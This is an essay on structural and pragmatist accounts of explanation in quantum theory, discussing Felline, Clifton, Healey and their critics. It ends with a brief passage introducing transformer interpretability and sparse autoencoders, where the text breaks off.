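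Dorato and Felline (2010), in *Scientific Explanation and Scientific Structuralism*, argue that structural explanations are independent of interpretation because they rely only on the theory's formal properties. Bohmians, Everettians and people with no view can all follow the same derivation. Hughes offered a structural explanation of the correlations between distant particles, but Felline points out that two of his four premises go beyond the mathematics. One treats quantum theory as an unorthodox theory of probability, and the other gives a rule for updating the probabilities after a measurement. Anyone who adopts these premises has to say what the probabilities are probabilities *of*, and has begun to interpret the theory. The interpretations also don't share all of their mathematics, since collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. One therefore has to check case by case whether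 an explanation is neutral.

### The uncertainty relation

Textbooks often introduce the uncertainty relation with a thought experiment of Heisenberg's, in which one finds a small body by bouncing light off it. Light of short wavelength locates the body precisely but changes its momentum a lot, while light of long wavelength disturbs it less but locates it less precisely. In *Structural Explanation* (University of Pittsburgh, 2009), which recounts a talk by Felline, John Norton objects that this story suggests the body has a definite position and momentum that our instruments are too crude to reveal. On most accounts of the theory's foundations, it does not have both.

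The structural explanation does without the microscope. One can build any wave function ψ(*x*) by adding up regular waves, each with its own wave number *k*, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. The Fourier transform φ(*k*) gives the amount of each wave in the mixture. A single regular wave goes on for ever, so to make a narrow bump one has to combine many different waves that reinforce each other in one place and cancel everywhere else. For example, take the bell-shaped, or Gaussian, wave function

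ψ(*x*) ∝ e^(−*x*²/4σ²).

Here |ψ|² has a spread (standard deviation) of Δ*x* = σ. The Fourier transform is another Gaussian,

φ(*k*) ∝ e^(−σ²*k*²),

and |φ|² has a spread of Δ*k* = 1/(2σ). The two spreads therefore always multiply to ½. If the spread in position is 1, the spread in wave number is 0.5, and squeezing the position spread to 0.1 raises the other to 5. No wave function of any other shape gives a smaller product. In quantum theory the momentum is *p* = ħ*k*, so

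Δ*x*Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2.

The same mathematics applies to sound. A short click contains a wide range of frequencies, and few people find this mysterious. The comparison makes the explanation more persuasive, but it also shows that the Fourier transform is not the whole explanation. The result applies to particles only because of the rule *p* = ħ*k* and the Born rule, which relates the widths of the two functions to the spreads of experimental results.

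This matters for Felline's claim that structural explanations are not just Hempel's deductions under another name. She argues that no law of nature implies the uncertainty relation without the mathematical properties of Fourier transforms. But the two rules just mentioned look a good deal like laws, and Hempel never asked anyone to make deductions without mathematics. She has a better argument, which is that some derivations of the same fact explain it better than others, and Hempel's account has no way to distinguish them. In 1929 Howard Robertson gave a more general derivation. If *A* and *B* are the operators that represent two quantities, and the angle brackets stand for the average in a given state, then

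Δ*A*Δ*B* ≥ ½|⟨*AB* − *BA*⟩|.

For position and momentum, *AB* − *BA* = *i*ħ, so the formula again gives ħ/2. It also covers other pairs of quantities, such as a particle's spin in two directions, and connects uncertainty to the fact that the order of the operators matters.

Whether the explanation is neutral depends on how one describes the phenomenon it explains. Felline describes it as the lack of simultaneous values for position and momentum. Bohmians could not fully accept this description, because their particles always have both a position and a velocity. They would agree that when experimenters prepare many particles in the same way, and measure position on some and momentum on others, the spreads of the results obey the inequality. So the explanation is neutral if one describes the phenomenon in terms of results, but this description again raises Bell's question about what counts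 as a measurement.

At Felline's talk, the philosopher Peter Machamer asked whether displaying mathematical abstractions could give understanding. She replied with the example of inertia. Before Galileo and Newton, people wanted to know what caused a body to keep moving in a straight line. Afterwards they accepted that there was no cause to find. Norton concluded from this that each new theory brings its own mode of explanation, and Clifton quotes Thomas Kuhn making a similar point. The example seems to support a weaker claim. Newtonians stopped asking what causes uniform motion because they took it as basic, not because they had derived it from anything. The uncertainty relation is in a better position than inertia, since it follows from other parts of quantum theory.

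Felline wants to keep causal explanations alongside structural ones. She borrows Salmon's example of a helium balloon that drifts forward in an accelerating aeroplane. One explanation is that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so the balloon floats forward, against the pull that passengers feel towards the back. Another is that the air presses harder at the back of the cabin and pushes the balloon forward. Both explanations help. Hughes doubted that an interpretation of quantum theory would add anything useful to a full account of its structure. Felline objects that, by the same reasoning, the kinetic theory should have added nothing to thermodynamics, but it plainly did.

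### Correlations in empty space

Clifton's main example is more ambitious because it concerns correlations that seem to have no causal explanation. In quantum field theory the vacuum is the state of lowest energy, but a detector placed in it still has a small chance of registering something. These fluctuations are correlated across space. For any result that someone might obtain in one region, any other separate region allows a measurement with a possible result that would make the first one as close to certain as one likes. Clifton compares this to a barometer in which every feature of the weather is matched to some feature of the instrument.

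Falling air pressure explains both the low reading on an ordinary barometer and the storm, but the correlations in the vacuum have no such common cause. The vacuum looks the same at all times, so any earlier events cited as the cause would be correlated in the same way and would also need explaining. The correlations also violate Bell's inequalities, which common-cause models of this kind have to obey. Clifton, Feldman and colleagues (1997), in *Hyperentangled States*, add that nobody could use the correlations to send a signal, because the result that makes the distant one nearly certain occurs by chance. The probability of that result falls exponentially with distance.

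One can derive the correlations from the restrictions that relativity places on the field's energy and momentum, but Clifton finds the proof unenlightening. He asks instead what a joint state has to be like to contain such correlations. Consider just two regions, each with two basic states, 0 and 1. Four numbers specify their joint state, one for each combination, and the squares of the numbers add up to 1. With a semicolon between the rows, two possible joint states are

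( 1/√2  0 ; 0  1/√2 ) and ( ½  ½ ; ½  ½ ).

In the state on the left, finding one region in 0 makes it certain that the other is also in 0. In the state on the right, a result in one region reveals nothing about the other. The mathematical difference is that the rows on the left are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others, while the rows on the right are identical. Clifton and his co-authors prove that the strong correlations require exactly this independence. If the rows are not independent, some measurement result in one region has probability zero, and no result elsewhere could make it likely.

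Now take three regions with *m*, *n* and *p* basic states. Their joint state is a three-dimensional box of *m* × *n* × *p* numbers. Choose a state for the first region and one for the second, and read off the numbers that go with each state of the third. This gives *mn* rows, each *p* numbers long. There can't be more independent rows than there are numbers in a row, just as there can't be more than three independent directions in ordinary space. So *mn* ≤ *p*. Slicing the box in the other two directions gives two more conditions:

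*mn* ≤ *p*, *pm* ≤ *n*, *np* ≤ *m*.

Multiplying the first inequality by *m* gives *m*²*n* ≤ *pm* ≤ *n*, so *m*² ≤ 1 and *m* = 1. Multiplying the first by *n* gives *mn*² ≤ *np* ≤ *m*, so *n* = 1. Multiplying the second by *p* gives *p*²*m* ≤ *np* ≤ *m*, so *p* = 1.

A region with only one state cannot fluctuate, so each region needs at least two. If the first two regions start with two states each, the third needs at least four. The second then needs at least eight, so the third needs at least sixteen, and so on without end. No finite numbers of states can therefore satisfy the inequalities. If any one of the three numbers is infinite, the other two must be as well, so each region must have infinitely many possible states.

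Once the regions have infinitely many states, the correlations are no longer unusual. Clifton and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to any joint state there is another with the full set of correlations. Their proof also implies that the states without the correlations are exceptional, in a standard topological sense. This second result matters because closeness alone doesn't show that the correlations are typical. There is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number, for example, yet most numbers are not fractions. By contrast, three particles with two basic states each can never have correlations of this kind, however entangled they are. Clifton concludes that anyone who uses the standard mathematics has already accepted many such states, and that much of the mystery disappears.

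He has explained how the correlations are possible and when they are impossible, which is a gain. It is less clear that he has explained the correlations in the vacuum, the state of lowest energy. Even if nearly all joint states have some property, it takes a further argument to show that the vacuum has it, and he set that argument aside as unenlightening. The derivation also leaves open how a result in one region comes to match a result in another.

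### Problems that Clifton admits

Clifton acknowledges difficulties, the most serious of which is Bell's problem of how a detector comes to have a definite reading. Clifton thinks that theories with definite readings include them in the definition of the model, so by his own condition these theories don't explain the readings. This seems hasty for the GRW theory, whose law mentions single particles and not pointers. Bohmian mechanics is harder to classify, because it gives every particle a position from the start and it is debatable whether this makes the pointer's position explicit. Clifton's condition is too loose to settle such cases, and *On structural accounts of model-explanations* raises the related worry that a structural criterion may count every model as explanatory.

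Another problem is surplus mathematics, or parts of a model with no counterpart in nature. Some of it is harmless, like the matrices Clifton ignored in the vacuum example because their squared entries don't add up to 1 and so would give probabilities that make no sense. Paraparticles are harder to dismiss. Quantum field theory requires that no measurement can tell identical particles apart. Two kinds of particle in nature meet this requirement, bosons (such as photons) and fermions (such as electrons). The mathematics also allows paraparticles, further kinds that nobody has observed. Clifton finds the theoretical arguments for excluding them unconvincing, and if all those arguments fail, a structuralist will have to accept the absence of paraparticles as a brute fact.

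Bell could disregard surplus mathematics, such as the potentials in Maxwell's theory, by denying that it was a beable. Someone who wants to explain phenomena without saying what exists can't do this so easily, and needs another reason to take some parts of the mathematics seriously and disregard others.

Quantum theory also has more than one mathematical formulation. The standard one begins with a space of states, while the algebraic one begins with the quantities that people can measure in each region of spacetime and allows many more states. Clifton believes that a structuralist has to choose between them, but Felline thinks that two good formulations can provide two good explanations, and that only someone who takes the structure itself to be real has to pick one. Her view makes structural explanation easier to defend, but weakens any suggestion that an explanation has identified the one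 structure responsible for the phenomenon.

Clifton says his most difficult challenge is to explain in what sense structural explanations are objective, since fitting phenomena into a unified mathematical model may be merely convenient. He suspects that an answer would require a full philosophy of mathematics, including an account of why some proofs show *why* a theorem is true while others show only *that* it is. Felline adopts a more pragmatic view from Peter Achinstein, who holds that something is an explanation only if someone offers it to make something understandable. That may be a sensible way to separate explanations from mere derivations, but it does little to answer Clifton's question about objectivity.

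### What realises the structure

Esfeld (2012), in *Ontic structural realism and the interpretation of quantum mechanics*, argues against the view that structure is all there is, because something has to realise a structure. He takes entanglement to be the structure most distinctive of quantum theory, and interpretations of the theory differ over what realises it. For Everettians, entanglement consists of correlations among objects that exist in many copies across different branches. In one version of the GRW theory it belongs to matter spread through space, and in another to a sparse pattern of point-like events called flashes. In Bohmian mechanics it shows up in the coordinated motion of particles. These worlds are so different that structural realists must choose among them to describe the world fully, and choosing takes them beyond structure. Esfeld had defended structural realism in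 earlier work, and he admits that he missed this problem then.

He also argues that entanglement alone does not explain why an interaction in one laboratory makes a difference to the probabilities in another. The interaction might do so because the universe branches or the quantum state collapses, among other possibilities.

Some structuralists reply that objects do exist, but are "thin", with no identity apart from their relations. Esfeld is willing to accept thin objects but asks which ones exist, and the reply does not answer that. Separating structural explanation from structural realism, as Felline does, is more promising. All the interpretations Esfeld lists contain entanglement, as he grants, so an explanation that uses only what they share will hold whichever of them is right. Esfeld responds that they may share little more than the experimental results and Bell's theorem.

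How damaging this is depends on what we want explained. The shared mathematics explains why no way of preparing a particle gives sharp results for both position and momentum, but not how distant results come to agree.

### Deriving quantum theory from principles about information

Felline later makes this division more exact in *It's a Matter of Principle* (2018), which examines attempts to reconstruct quantum theory from a few principles about what people can and cannot do with information. In one, Clifton, Jeffrey Bub and Hans Halvorson start from a very general mathematical framework and add two prohibitions. Nobody can send information to a distant system merely by measuring a nearby one, and nobody can perfectly copy the information in an unknown state. (They also add a third principle, about a cryptographic task, but its role is doubtful.) The ban on signalling implies that quantities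 belonging to separate systems commute, so the order of their operators makes no difference. The ban on copying implies that some quantities within each system do not commute, and together these results imply that entangled states exist.

Felline thinks this explains why the world is non-local, because we can vary the principles and see what changes. Without the ban on copying, the theory becomes classical. Without the ban on signalling, distant systems are no longer independent and the non-locality is stronger than in quantum theory. So the reconstruction lets us answer something like Woodward's what-if questions, although nobody could intervene on a principle of physics.

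Other researchers ask why the world isn't *more* non-local. Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich imagined a pair of boxes, one for Alice and one for Bob. Each person enters 0 or 1 and receives 0 or 1. The two outputs differ if both people entered 1, and agree otherwise. Each output looks random by itself, so Alice and Bob can't use the boxes to send signals. If the inputs are random, classical devices can follow this rule at most 75% of the time and entangled particles about 85% of the time, while the imaginary boxes always follow it. Gilles Brassard and colleagues showed that sufficiently strong correlations of this sort would let Alice and Bob calculate any yes-or-no function of their separate data by exchanging a single bit. They conjectured that communication can't be that easy in nature. Researchers later extended the result to some much weaker correlations, but when Felline wrote, extending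 it to every correlation beyond the quantum ones was still a hope.

None of this explains how the correlations come about. The measures of information used in these reconstructions quantify how strongly systems are correlated, regardless of what the systems are made of or what happens between them. Everettians, who maintain that the non-locality is only apparent, and Bohmians, who maintain that it is real, can both accept the principles. One might answer that there is no process to describe, just as nothing squeezes the metre stick. Felline (2015) argues in *Mechanisms meet Structural Explanation* that some phenomena in fundamental physics have structural explanations and no underlying mechanism. But to put quantum correlations in this class, one would have to show that the structure of information is as basic as the geometry of spacetime, which the reconstructions alone do not do.

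The explanations also depend on what one compares quantum theory with. The framework that Clifton, Bub and Halvorson use already excludes some hidden-variable theories, so their principles explain less than they first appear to. One could also reverse the derivation, taking entanglement as an axiom and proving the ban on copying as a theorem, which raises the flagpole problem again. Felline accepts this consequence. She thinks explanations have a fixed direction only when they are causal or of another kind that supplies one, and that here the right direction depends on which axioms organise the theory best. Clifton's worry about objectivity remains, since two equally good sets of axioms could explain the same facts in opposite directions.

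## Healey: a model can help explain without describing

A set of axioms does not determine which facts explain which, so Healey looks at the people who use explanations. In *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain*, Healey argues that scientists want explanations partly because each of them occupies one place at one time and cannot find out directly about most of what happens elsewhere or later. A good explanation helps them use the information they can get to form expectations about things they cannot yet know. They can usually get information about the past but not the future, so they prefer explanations that run from earlier conditions to later events. This preference would deal with the flagpole case, since a builder can know the height of a pole before it casts any shadow. Axioms have no dates, so for them Healey relies on something closer to unification and treats a principle as more basic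 if it guides the construction of many otherwise unrelated models.

On Healey's account, to explain a regularity one must show that anyone who accepts the theory should expect it in the circumstances, and say what it depends on. The first requirement is Hempel's idea without his insistence on deducing everything from laws. The second comes from the philosopher Lina Jansson, who regards it as the difference between explaining a phenomenon and merely describing it. Neither requires the theory to describe anything new.

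### What Newton's model adds

Most explanations in classical physics describe something new. To explain Kepler's laws, a Newtonian represents a planet as very many particles with mass, each attracted by all the particles of the sun. She then simplifies this to one planet and a fixed sun, derives relations that correspond to Kepler's laws, and argues that they still hold approximately once she allows for the other planets. She can also work out what would have happened under different conditions. For example, a much faster planet would have escaped the sun along a parabola or hyperbola.

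Some terms in her model stand for the paths and timings in Kepler's laws. Others stand for the masses and forces that Newton added, and the derivation does not work without them. Healey thinks quantum models have no terms of the second kind. Quantum states and operators are indispensable to the calculation, but they do not stand for any property of the system. He accepts that quantum theory therefore "by itself explains nothing". People use it to explain things, together with descriptions they get from elsewhere.

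### From a description to an expectation

These descriptions consist of magnitude claims, which state that a physical quantity of a system has a value in some range. One of Healey's examples is "The fourth photon will strike the left-hand side of the screen." A magnitude claim can concern things nobody could see, and can even mention Planck's constant. By contrast, the statement that a tritium nucleus has an even chance of decaying within 12.3 years may be true, but Healey thinks its purpose is to advise people how strongly to expect the decay, not to describe the nucleus.

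Healey illustrates the procedure with an experiment that Markus Arndt's group published in 2009. The group sent C60 molecules (cages of sixty carbon atoms) through two gratings in a vacuum and caught them on a silicon surface. They then moved the surface about a metre and scanned it with a microscope that can pick out single atoms. In an area of roughly two square micrometres, they found between one and two thousand molecules, arranged in bands.

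The explanation starts by describing the experiment without quantum theory. Molecules of a known speed leave an oven, pass through gratings of known dimensions and collect in bands. A physicist infers a quantum state from this description. The speed justifies starting with a regular wave of the corresponding momentum, the gratings restrict how the wave can continue, and the Schrödinger equation gives its form at the silicon. The inference is not deductive, and a physicist would withdraw it if the observed statistics went against it.

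She next uses decoherence to decide which magnitude claims she may use. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Healey holds that a claim's content depends on what people can reliably infer from it and what they can reliably infer it from. Suppose someone says that a molecule went through the left-hand slit of a grating. Normally we could infer that blocking the other slits would have made no difference to where it might land. At the gratings, where almost nothing in the surroundings records the molecule's position, this inference fails, and so do most others like it, so Healey concludes that the claim has hardly any content. When the molecule binds to the silicon, decoherence is massive. Someone who says that it is at a certain spot can then infer that the microscope will find it there tomorrow. Arndt's group saw no clustering over two weeks, which supports this inference. Healey calls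 permission to use a claim in this way a "licence".

The Born rule then assigns a probability to each licensed claim about where a molecule is on the silicon. These probabilities rise and fall across the surface, so anyone who accepts quantum theory should expect a large number of molecules to form bands with the calculated spacing. The bands depend on the speed of the molecules and the geometry of the gratings, because if those had been different, the right quantum state to assign would have been different too. Nobody has to mention measurement until someone looks at the microscope's image. Unlike a Bohmian, Healey has no account of how any particular molecule reached its spot.

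Explaining why atoms are stable takes one more step. Classical physics predicted that the electron in a hydrogen atom would radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus. The textbook explanation is that the atom's average energy has a lower limit of −13.6 electronvolts, but a limit on an average doesn't obviously prevent an individual atom from collapsing. Healey replies that whenever decoherence licenses a claim about the atom's energy, the Born rule gives zero probability to a value below the limit, so nobody should expect the atom to collapse.

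Bulk matter is a harder case for Healey's account. If the energy of matter fell faster than in proportion to the number of atoms, pouring one half-full glass of water into another would release energy. In 1967 Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard showed why this does not happen, but they had to assume that electrons are fermions, since the result fails for bosons. "Electrons are fermions" seems to be a new description of electrons that comes from quantum theory. Healey grants that it is true and that it is "not simply wrong" to call it a description, but he maintains that its main function is to restrict which quantum states people may assign to electrons. This is one of the less comfortable parts of his account, because if glasses of water would behave quite differently were electrons bosons, it is hard to see why being a fermion should not count as a property of electrons.

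### One matrix for several devices

A half-silvered mirror lets half the light through and reflects the rest, so it has two inputs and two outputs. If we write the quantum state of a photon as a pair of numbers, one for each path, a standard model of the mirror is the matrix

*B* = (1/√2)( 1  *i* ; *i*  1 ),

where *i* is the square root of −1 and a semicolon separates the rows. A photon that arrives on the upper path has the state (1, 0). Applying *B* once gives

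(1/√2)(1, *i*),

and the Born rule gives a probability of |1/√2|² = ½ for one output and |*i*/√2|² = ½ for the other. Now let the two paths meet at a second, identical mirror. Applying *B* again gives

½(1 + *i*², *i* + *i*) = (0, *i*),

so the probabilities are 0 and 1, and every photon leaves by the lower exit. If each mirror had simply sent photons one way or the other at random, half would have left by each.

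The model also shows what the result depends on. A piece of glass that delays light on the lower path by half a wavelength changes the state between the mirrors to (1/√2)(1, −*i*). The second mirror turns this into (1, 0), and every photon leaves by the upper exit instead. If something records which path each photon takes, the interference disappears and the photons divide evenly between the exits.

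Physicists use the same mathematics for very different equipment. Healey gives the example of one type of term in the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a state changes under the Schrödinger equation. They use it for half-silvered mirrors, for superconducting resonators, and for laser beams that partly overlap and have the right tuning. In the simplest case, this term leads to matrices of the form

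( cos θ  *i* sin θ ; *i* sin θ  cos θ ).

An angle of 45° gives *B*, and 90° gives the effect of applying *B* twice. For a mirror, θ depends on the coating. For two resonators (circuits in which energy oscillates), it depends on how strongly they interact and for how long. The two numbers in the state then give the probabilities of finding the energy in one resonator or the other, and have nothing to do with paths.

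The matrix *B* contains nothing about glass, silver or electric current, so you can't tell from it whether the device is a mirror or a pair of circuits. Healey concludes that we do not literally represent a half-silvered mirror by the beam-splitter Hamiltonian. We learn to associate the two, then use the mathematics to work out what to expect.

Still, *B* is the right matrix only for a device that divides light evenly, absorbs almost none of it and keeps no record of the path. A structuralist could say that the matrix represents these features, and that devices must have something in common if one matrix works for all of them. Healey can agree that the features are real, because an engineer can state and check them in terms of light intensities. But he would say that they are represented by the description that justifies using the matrix, not by the matrix itself. The example doesn't settle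 this disagreement, but it does show that we can learn from a model what to expect from a device, and how to change the device, even if the model leaves open what the device is made of.

Healey's account of Bose–Einstein condensates uses probabilities in a subtler way. In these condensates, physicists assign many bosons the same single-particle state. In 1997 experimenters divided a magnetic trap with a laser beam, cooled the atoms on each side until they condensed separately, and then switched off the laser so that the two clouds spread into each other. Light shone through the overlap showed regular bands. The bands are surprising because the Born probabilities for a single atom contain no interference term. But the joint probabilities for many atoms contain strong correlations, and a beam of light interacts with a great many atoms at once. Each run should therefore show bands, in positions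 that vary randomly between runs, and the sum of many runs should be a smooth distribution. Healey's magnitude claims here concern where the atoms were when they absorbed light, and he does not infer that they had definite positions in the cloud beforehand.

### Whether these explanations are structural

Healey answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether quantum explanations are structural. He rejects any account like Clifton's on which features of the model must correspond to features of the world, because he thinks quantum models do not represent physical systems. But he agrees that the models' shared mathematical structure lets physicists understand many different phenomena in the same way.

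Interference among three paths is a good example. If *A*, *B* and *C* now stand for the wave functions for three paths, squaring their sum gives

|*A* + *B* + *C*|² = |*A*|² + |*B*|² + |*C*|² + *I*(*AB*) + *I*(*BC*) + *I*(*CA*),

where each *I* is the interference between two of the paths. There is no further term that involves all three at once. Urbasi Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2010 with up to three slits, in one case using single photons, and their results agreed with it. The derivation is purely structural, but Healey insists that Born probabilities are just numbers until someone specifies physical conditions that make them good guides to belief.

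This has an odd consequence for Clifton's explanation of correlations in the vacuum. A world in the vacuum state would presumably contain no agents and, more importantly, no environment that could produce decoherence, so no claim about a magnitude would have enough content for the Born rule to apply to it. Healey thinks Clifton's point survives because it also holds for less idealised states of the field.

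### The reply to Bell

Bell wanted an exact formulation of quantum mechanics that specifies what exists. In *Pragmatist Quantum Realism*, Healey (2018) thinks he can give an exact formulation without specifying what exists. He drops the rule that measurement collapses the state, and restates the Born rule so that it assigns probabilities to magnitude claims without mentioning measurement, apparatus or observers. Some vagueness remains about how much decoherence is enough to license a claim, but Healey argues that this vagueness is in the theory's application, not in its formulation. Applying any theory takes skill that nobody can write down completely, and a good physicist can usually tell when the Born rule is appropriate without modelling decoherence.

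Bell's question about how "and" becomes "or" is much less of a problem for Healey, because he does not read the density matrix as a description of the pointer and so does not need to get a definite reading out of it. He expects exactly one of the licensed claims about the pointer to be true, and uses the matrix only to decide which claims he can sensibly make and how strongly to believe each. His position is consistent, but in effect it assumes "or" from the beginning instead of deriving it.

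It is less clear that Healey has removed the shifty split. Two physicists who disagree about whether a counter had a definite reading can now build a larger model of the counter and its surroundings and see how small the interference terms become. This improves on the textbook rules, but the terms never vanish exactly in such models, so the calculation does not give a point at which "the counter has fired" becomes meaningful. Healey can say that content comes in degrees. Someone who shares Bell's outlook will find it strange that whether a molecule has a position depends on how much anyone could infer from saying so.

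Healey admits that this leaves a "gappy" story about the world. When experimenters test Bell's inequalities with photons, for instance, he thinks there is nothing significant to say about the polarisation of each entangled photon before it reaches a detector. He points out that people did not call Newton's theory anti-realist because it left out what connected the sun to the earth across empty space, and that Einstein later filled that gap. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Healey's gaps concern the properties of the objects themselves, whereas the earth always has a position in Newton's theory.

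### Objectivity without an ontology

Healey, in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, argues that quantum states can be objective even if they describe nothing, because objectivity need not consist in accurate representation. It is an objective fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and we know this because the proof conforms to norms of good reasoning. He thinks physicists' practice makes quantum states objective in a similar way. Experimenters check whether they have prepared the state they intended. Builders of quantum computers measure error rates and try to reduce them, and there can be errors only if there is something to get right.

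A quantum state is correct only relative to a physical situation, whether or not anyone occupies that situation. In *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics*, Healey applies this to a pair of entangled photons that reach distant polarisers, Alice's and Bob's, set at the same angle. The correct probability that Alice's photon will pass is ½ for someone whom news of Bob's result could not yet have reached, but 1 for someone placed where they could have learned that Bob's photon passed. Healey maintains that the available information has changed but nothing has happened to Alice's photon, so he sees no action at a distance.

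Healey extends this relativity to measurement outcomes. Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who performs a measurement inside a perfectly isolated laboratory while Wigner waits outside. Her apparatus has decohered relative to her situation but not relative to Wigner's. Healey therefore holds that she is right to say her measurement has an outcome and that Wigner is right to deny it. This is hard to accept, but it is not arbitrary, because several recent theorems show that absolute outcomes conflict with other plausible assumptions in elaborate versions of the story. Nobody can build such a laboratory, and Healey expects everyone to agree about the outcomes of measurements in ordinary ones.

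The LIGO observatory illustrates his view more practically. LIGO detects gravitational waves by using lasers to monitor tiny changes in the distances between mirrors. Its engineers improve its sensitivity with "squeezed" light, reducing the uncertainty in either the light's amplitude or its phase while increasing it in the other. To do this they need the quantum theory of light, which they also use to calculate how likely the light is to free charges in a detector. LIGO's output is a series of distances between mirrors. Physicists use quantum theory to measure these distances better, but Healey notes that they do not represent them as quantum observables when they analyse the experiment.

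### Wilson's reliable oracle

Alastair Wilson (2018), reviewing Healey's book *The Quantum Revolution in Philosophy*, suggests that on Healey's view we should rename the quantum state the "predictor". He then asks why correct predictors work. Healey had raised this problem himself, writing that without an account of what makes a state the right one to assign, relying on it would be like trusting an oracle with a good record. He answered that the physical conditions behind the assignment are reliably correlated with the statistics that the state leads one to expect. Wilson thinks this amounts to saying that quantum theory is a reliable predictor because it is a reliable predictor. He also asks why its predictions have such peculiar limits, so that in some circumstances certain properties are fully predictable and others cannot even be meaningfully discussed.

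Healey's reply is better than Wilson allows when the question concerns a particular regularity. An oracle announces what will happen without revealing what it depends on, whereas the explanation of the C60 bands identifies the speed of the molecules and the dimensions of the gratings, and an experimenter can change either and check the result. But the explanation doesn't tell us why such conditions generally go with those statistics. Healey could treat the connection as basic, as Newton treated the law of gravitation. But Newton's law is about masses, while the Born rule, as Healey understands it, is about what to believe, and it is reasonable to ask what about the world makes such a rule succeed so well.

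Wilson makes a similar complaint about entangled particles. Healey declines to call the dependence between distant results causal, because nobody can manipulate one result to bring about the other. Wilson thinks the dependence is just as mysterious if it isn't called causal. He also objects that Healey can explain only statistical regularities, not single events, but that limit applies to any theory on which single events happen by chance.

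### Where new words come from

Wallace objects that physicists do more with quantum theory than a view like Healey's seems able to explain. He allows that such a view can account for successful predictions about slow-moving particles. But physicists also talk about lasers and superconductors, which he says they define in quantum-mechanical terms, and about properties such as strangeness and colour charge. Healey says the Standard Model, the quantum theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, has enabled people to make claims about these properties. Wallace does not see how it could have done so if it describes nothing.

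In reply, Leighton (2025), in *Quantum Theory and Novel Scientific Language*, argues that a pragmatist can get new vocabulary from experiments and from classical theories. Anyone who cools a piece of lead while measuring its resistance and the magnetic field inside it will find that both vanish below a certain temperature, and can call the material a superconductor without using quantum theory. Strangeness came from cosmic rays. In 1947 physicists expected the lambda particle to decay in about 10⁻²³ seconds, but it lasted about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, roughly ten trillion times longer, and they introduced a new property to account for this. For colour charge, Leighton turns to classical chromodynamics, a non-quantum counterpart of the theory of quarks. It represents the three colours a quark can have as

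(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Classical chromodynamics does not fit the evidence the way quantum chromodynamics does, but Leighton needs it only as a source of concepts. Physicists describe quarks in these classical terms, then use the quantum theory to decide what to believe about them. Leighton challenges his opponents to name anything physicists generally accept as real that nobody could have introduced in these ways.

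His answer works well for superconductors but less well for things further from ordinary laboratory observation. The lambda particle surprised physicists only because they expected it to decay quickly, and by 1947 such expectations drew on a good deal of quantum theory. Leighton could respond that physicists used the theory only to form an expectation, which is what a pragmatist recommends. Colour charge is a harder case because the evidence for it comes largely through quantum chromodynamics itself. We also learned the word "position" from everyday life and a theory that turned out to be false, but we can check positions with a ruler. It seems odd to take the concept of colour from a theory that failed and deny that the successful theory describes colour.

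Wallace's objection about the theory's reach has less force against Healey's view. The Bohmian and collapse theories struggle with light because they need an account of what it consists of. For Healey, a quantum field is a mathematical object that represents nothing in the system, and he uses it as he uses a wave function. Depending on the surroundings, a model of a laser licenses claims about either the number of photons in its light or the light's frequency. He does not have to decide whether the light is made of particles or waves.

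### Jansson's restriction and Menon's alternative

Many philosophers consider it nearly a truism that an explanation must represent its subject accurately. If Healey gives up this requirement, he needs another way to distinguish explanations from things that merely resemble them. Jansson (2020) addresses this problem in *Can Pragmatism about Quantum Theory Handle Objectivity about Explanations?* with a criterion that systematically restricts the roles non-representational resources can play in an explanation. Under this criterion, quantum states and the Born rule may be part of an explanation but not its "explanatory initial input". She argues that this lets a pragmatist keep an objective distinction, but with some loss of explanatory power.

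The restriction fits Healey's treatment of the C60 molecules fairly well, since he starts with the oven and the gratings and assigns a quantum state only on that basis, but it fits less well with explanations that start from the state. A physicist who explains a condensate's behaviour by saying that most of its atoms share one state would presumably have to add the physical conditions that justify assigning that state. Healey concedes that physicists still need to clarify how to get from the physical conditions to the state for some high-temperature superconductors.

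In *The inferentialist guide to quantum mechanics*, Menon accepts Healey's starting point in Brandom's philosophy but not his conclusion. He compares quantum theory, as Healey understands it, to a dishwasher manual. The manual is about the world but doesn't describe it, and our ordinary knowledge of dishwashers supplies the description. Menon believes that quantum theory is sometimes like this, but that in other circumstances, including all our ordinary talk about observable things, it can describe the world on its own.

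Menon's argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Huw Price. A term can have a role in what people infer, and it can also vary with something in the environment, as a speedometer reading varies with the speed of a car. "Unicorn" only has a role in inference, while "Big Ben" does both. Even if a term's content always comes from its role in inference, the term may still track something, so Healey's theory of meaning alone does not show that quantum states represent nothing. The beam-splitter matrix seems to support Menon, because the right value of θ changes when someone changes the coating on the mirror. Healey could point out that the correct quantum state of a system may differ from one situation to another, but this would not show that quantum states track nothing, because a system's velocity may also differ between situations and a speedometer can still measure it.

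Peter Lewis argues in *Pragmatism and the Content of Quantum Mechanics* that physicists give content to claims about physical systems in many more contexts than pragmatists allow. This is awkward for Healey, who wants to understand the theory by looking at how people use it. He can reply that physicists sometimes say more than they are entitled to, but then he has to justify his limits on their claims by something other than their practice.

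## How interpretability explains many behaviours with the same features

Whether or not Lewis's objection to Healey succeeds, it makes sense to look at how people use a model before deciding what its elements describe. Interpretability researchers have a fairly settled procedure for explaining a network's behaviour with features, although they haven't agreed on a definition of a feature.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each position separately.

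### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to pull apart features that are spread over the same neurons. It takes an activation vector *x* and rewrites it approximately as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Here *b* is a fixed vector (the bias), the *d*'s are directions from a learned dictionary, and the *f*'s are weights that depend on *x*. The autoencoder calculates each weight from *x* much as a neuron would, using learned coefficients and a cut-off below which the weight is zero. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, but for any given input nearly all the weights are zero.

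Training adjusts the dictionary and the coefficients to make the following quantity small, where *x̂* is the rewritten vector:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero *f*'s).

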